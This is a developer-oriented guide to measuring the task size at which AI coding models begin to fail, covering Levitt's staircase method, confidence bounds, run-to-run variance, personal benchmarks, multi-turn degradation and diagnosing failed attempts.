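The choice of test inputs matters more than their number. If a parcel function should charge the higher price only for weights above 10 but also charges it at exactly 10, tests with weights of 5 and 20 will pass, and only a test at exactly 10 will expose the mistake. Useful tests include values at and on either side of every limit, empty or impossible inputs, and combinations such as a heavy express parcel.

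### The staircase method

*Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (Levitt, 1971) describes a family of procedures for finding a threshold with few trials. In the simplest, a researcher plays a tone, makes it quieter after each correct response and makes it louder after each mistake. The volume soon moves up and down around the level that the listener detects half the time. A developer can apply the same rule to coding tasks by choosing a larger task after each success and a smaller one after each failure. The task size then settles near the size the model handles half the time.

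A user who needs a higher success rate can make moving up harder. Under Levitt's three-in-a-row rule, the tasks grow only after three successes in a row and shrink after any failure. If the model succeeds with probability p at some size, the chance of three successes in a row is p³. The staircase settles where moving up and moving down are equally likely:

p³ = 0.5, so p = 0.794

That is close enough to 80% for most purposes. Requiring two successes in a row finds the 70.7% point, and requiring four finds the 84.1% point. Finding the 95% point would require 13 or 14 in a row, which makes the method very slow.

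The invented run below uses the three-in-a-row rule and changes the task size by two requirements at a time. Until the first failure, the size goes up after a single success. *Subjective Difficulty in a Verbal Recognition-based Memory Task* (2021) started its staircase the same way when measuring how many letters people could remember.

| Stage | Requirements | Results | Next move | Turning point |
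|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | pass | up | |
| 2 | 6 | pass | up | |
| 3 | 8 | pass | up | |
| 4 | 10 | fail | down | 10 |
| 5 | 8 | pass, pass, fail | down | |
| 6 | 6 | pass, pass, pass | up | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | pass, pass, pass | up | |
| 8 | 10 | pass, fail | down | 10 |
| 9 | 8 | pass, fail | down | |
| 10 | 6 | pass, pass, pass | up | 6 |
| 11 | 8 | pass, pass, fail | down | 8 |
| 12 | 6 | pass, pass, pass | stop | 6 |

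A turning point is a size at which the direction changes. The estimate is the average of the six turning points, 46 / 6, or about 7.7 requirements. The run took 26 attempts. The model passed all ten attempts at six requirements, nine of 12 at eight and one of three at ten, so a threshold between six and eight looks reasonable.

Levitt recommends continuing until there are at least six or eight turning points and using an even number of upward and downward runs. A first step twice the ideal size loses about a quarter of the method's efficiency, while a first step half the ideal size loses nearly all of it. A developer who doesn't know where the threshold lies should therefore start with large steps and halve them later, for example after the third run. *Readability Research* (2021) adds that a staircase may never settle on a good estimate if it starts too far from the threshold.

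The only assumption Levitt considers essential is that success changes steadily in one direction as the level changes. Requirements drawn from one pool should satisfy this, but a mixed collection of tasks sorted by lines of code may not, because length explained little of GPT-4o's failures on single functions. Testing models has one advantage over testing human listeners, who can notice the rule and adjust their answers. A model can't do this if each attempt starts in a new conversation and the developer has switched off any memory of past chats.

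A staircase gives one point on the success curve. To see how steeply success falls, the developer can choose several sizes in advance, run the same number of attempts at each and fit a curve like METR's. Levitt points out that this takes more trials than a staircase to locate a single threshold, since many of the trials are far from the threshold.

### How little a few successes prove

A model that succeeds half the time will pass three attempts in a row one time in eight. In general, a model with success rate p passes n independent attempts in a row with probability pⁿ. A model with a 55% success rate passes five in a row about 5% of the time, so five successes out of five show, at 95% confidence, only that the true rate is above about 55%. For n attempts without a failure, the lower limit on the true rate is 0.05^(1/n).

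| Attempts, all successful | At 95% confidence, the true success rate is above |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 14 | 81% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

One failure considerably raises the number of attempts needed. With one failure, it takes 22 attempts to show a success rate above 80% and 93 to show one above 95%.

The model's true success rate also has to be well above what the user requires for it to have a good chance of passing such a check. A model that succeeds 90% of the time will pass 14 attempts in a row only 23% of the time. The staircase estimate is usually good enough for everyday decisions. The longer check is worth running when a wrong program could do serious harm and nobody will review the code.

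The arithmetic assumes that each attempt is a new example of the work, so it doesn't hold for repeated attempts at one task. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran OpenAI's Astra model five times on each of 50 tasks that involve operating a computer. The model passed 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times out of five, and six tasks never. Allowing five attempts instead of one raised its score only from 87.2% to 88.0%. A user who tried one of the 42 tasks 14 times would have seen 14 successes and learned almost nothing about the other eight.

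Coding agents built on weaker models vary more between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each coding agent ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An agent built on DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks in a single attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times, so its result on more than a third of the tasks depended on chance.

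The average over all 500 tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between an agent's best and worst runs. Setting the temperature to zero, which is supposed to make a model's choice of words non-random, did not eliminate these differences. A user with 20 tasks can expect much larger swings. A fixed budget is usually best spent on more tasks with a few attempts at each.

### Building tests from past work

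Developers who already use AI can take realistic test tasks from their past conversations with it. *My benchmark for large language models* (Carlini, 2024) collects nearly 100 tests from Carlini's own conversations with models. Most involve starting a new program from a description, changing existing code, or answering a question that is hard to phrase as a web search. Carlini worded the requests plainly, without elaborate prompts meant to raise scores, because the aim was to test ordinary use.

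The benchmark runs each test and checks the result automatically. In one test, the model has to write a C program that draws an American flag as an image file. The benchmark extracts the code, runs it in an isolated environment, shows the image to a second model and asks which flag it is. The test passes if the reply contains "United States" or "USA".

The collection later grew to about 140 tests. GPT-4o scored 48% on it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 67% and o3-mini 70%. In five attempts at each test, GPT-4o passed roughly 30% of the tests every time and never passed roughly 40%. In one group of tests, it failed more often as the same kind of task got harder. It translated a very simple Python program into C in all five attempts and another program in four, but it never translated one containing a loop that makes the translation difficult. o3-mini translated that program in both of its attempts.

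The 48% score depends on the mix of tests, which vary in kind as well as difficulty. A few more easy ones would have raised it, so it doesn't mark the point where a model starts to fail. Carlini describes the benchmark as personal and does not mind if a model passes by remembering an answer. That is reasonable for someone who only wants the answer, but a developer who wants to predict how a model will do on new work is better off keeping the tests private. Carlini's are on GitHub, so later models may have trained on them.

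ezyang (2025), in *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark*, built a similar collection with a stricter rule for choosing tasks. A task goes in only if a leading model has failed it. To write the test, ezyang starts from the failed program and whatever showed that it was wrong. For changes to an existing project, the developer can save the version of the code from before the change and run each new model on that.

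A collection of only failures helps a developer spot when a new model can do something its predecessors couldn't. But it exaggerates how often the current model fails. It also exaggerates improvement, since the model failed some of the tasks only by chance and will solve them on a rerun. To find where the model starts to fail, the developer also needs tasks that the model got right.

### One message or several

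Spreading a request over several messages can sharply lower the point at which a model starts to fail. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 600 instructions covering six kinds of task, including writing Python functions from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench.

The researchers split each instruction into small pieces. For the parcel function, the first message might ask for a function that prices a parcel, the next might say that heavy parcels cost 9, and a later one that express doubles the price. A small model played the user and gave at most one piece per message. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. For comparison, the researchers also gave each model the original instruction in one message, and all the pieces in one message as a bulleted list. They ran every combination ten times,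 more than 200,000 conversations in all. These are the average scores for Python functions:

| Model | Original instruction | Bulleted list | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 82.9% | 61.3% |
| o3 | 86.4% | 87.2% | 53.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0% | 76.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6% | 88.7% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 97.1% | 70.9% |

GPT-4o's failure rate more than tripled in the conversations, even though it received the same information. The bulleted list lowered performance much less, so the rewording can't explain most of the drop. The conversations also gave models extra chances, since they could answer after every message and one correct answer was enough. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse in the conversations too.

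Models typically wrote a full program too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then kept their first answer even when later messages contradicted it. When the request was spread over a conversation, a model's best runs were only somewhat worse than with a single message, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting the request into two messages was enough to cause the problem.

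Repeating the requirements in the same conversation helped only partly. Across four kinds of task, GPT-4o averaged 59.1% when each message gave one piece of the requirements, and 76.6% when a final message restated them all. It averaged 90.9% when it got the same requirements as a list at the start of a new conversation. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have said, then take that summary to a new conversation.

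In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to unreliable models. Under either explanation, a threshold measured in a long, wandering conversation reflects more than the model's ability to write the program.

Splitting a request across several messages can also help. *FronTalk* (2026) found that GPT-4o did better on web page projects when it received the requests one at a time rather than all at once, though some other models did worse. The effect probably depends on whether new messages change earlier work. Each new detail about the parcel function changes a program the model has already written, but a contact form can be added without changing the rest of the page. Laban and colleagues found no loss on translation, where each message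 only added sentences to translate.

Later requests can still break code that worked earlier in the conversation. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models in eight-turn conversations on 542 programming tasks. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the tasks lost some behaviour that had worked before, and later turns rarely restored it. Requests to handle errors or accept more kinds of input broke the most. A developer who works in long conversations should rerun all the old tests after every change, and can find the conversation length at which failures begin by adding messages while keeping the program the same size.

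Newer models do somewhat better in conversation. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated the experiment on models from GPT-5 onwards, the average loss fell from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small open models to answer in conversation as they would with a single message, and the models recovered 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

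### Working out why an attempt failed

A test can fail even when the task isn't too hard for the model. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reviewed more than 160 scholarly works and found that many apparent model failures begin in the system around the model. A user can check by removing one suspected cause, keeping everything else the same and running the task again.

| Suspected cause | What the output looks like | What to change before rerunning |
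|---|---|---|
| Vague request | Sensible code that does something other than the tests expect | State the missing detail |
| Cut-off reply | Code that ends in the middle of a statement | Raise the output limit or ask for less code per reply |
| Unfamiliar library | Calls to functions that don't exist or that belong to another version | Paste in the relevant documentation |
| Faulty test | Code that looks right, and a correct program written by hand also fails | Repair the test |
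| Stopped early | Working code with parts missing | Ask the model to continue |
| Task too hard | Different mistakes each time, despite all these changes | Split the task |

ezyang gives an example of a vague request. A model had to adapt a program that turns recordings of a terminal into animated images, so that it wrote out the frames as text instead. The new program chose different moments at which to record a frame. Once ezyang explained how the original grouped frames, the model got it right. It had the ability all along, although ezyang thought that it should have worked out the rule from the source code and kept the task for that reason. A user who expects the same has found a real weakness, while a user who is happy to write longer requests has not.

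A library is likely to be unfamiliar to the model if it is rare or if its current version came out after the model's training data ended. A user can also ask for the same logic without the library. If the model succeeds, the size of the task did not cause the failure.

Some models also stop before the work is finished. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) asked agents to build whole software projects without human help. GPT-5 took an average of 78 turns per project, compared with 182 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its low score came largely from unfinished projects. The researchers suggest that GPT-5's design favours checking in with a person, so a user who answers it could get much further than the score implies.

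One rerun is too few to identify a cause. If a task failed all five times and then passed all five with the documentation pasted in, the library was almost certainly the problem. But an improvement from one success in five to three in five would happen by chance about a quarter of the time even if the documentation made no difference.

### Measuring again for each new model

A threshold measured on one model is weak evidence of where the next will fail. o1 easily beat GPT-4o on contest problems but did worse on long web projects, so a user who picked o1 for a long web project because of its contest results would have chosen the wrong model. OpenAI also updated GPT-4o without changing its name, so developers who use the API should request a dated version.

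The second measurement takes much less work, since the tasks and tests already exist. The developer can start the staircase at the old threshold with a large step. If the new model passes everything, the collection needs bigger tasks, as METR's did in 2026.

Running both models on the same tasks makes a small collection more informative. Jarmak advises comparing results task by task, because this leaves less uncertainty than comparing two averages. Suppose an old model solves 24 of 40 tasks and a new one solves 29. The new model solves six that the old one fails, and fails one that the old one solves. The other 33 results are the same, so only those seven tasks help distinguish the models. If the models were equally good, the new one would do better on at least six of the seven about 6% of the time. The new model is probably better, and a few more tasks near the old threshold would confirm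 whether it is.
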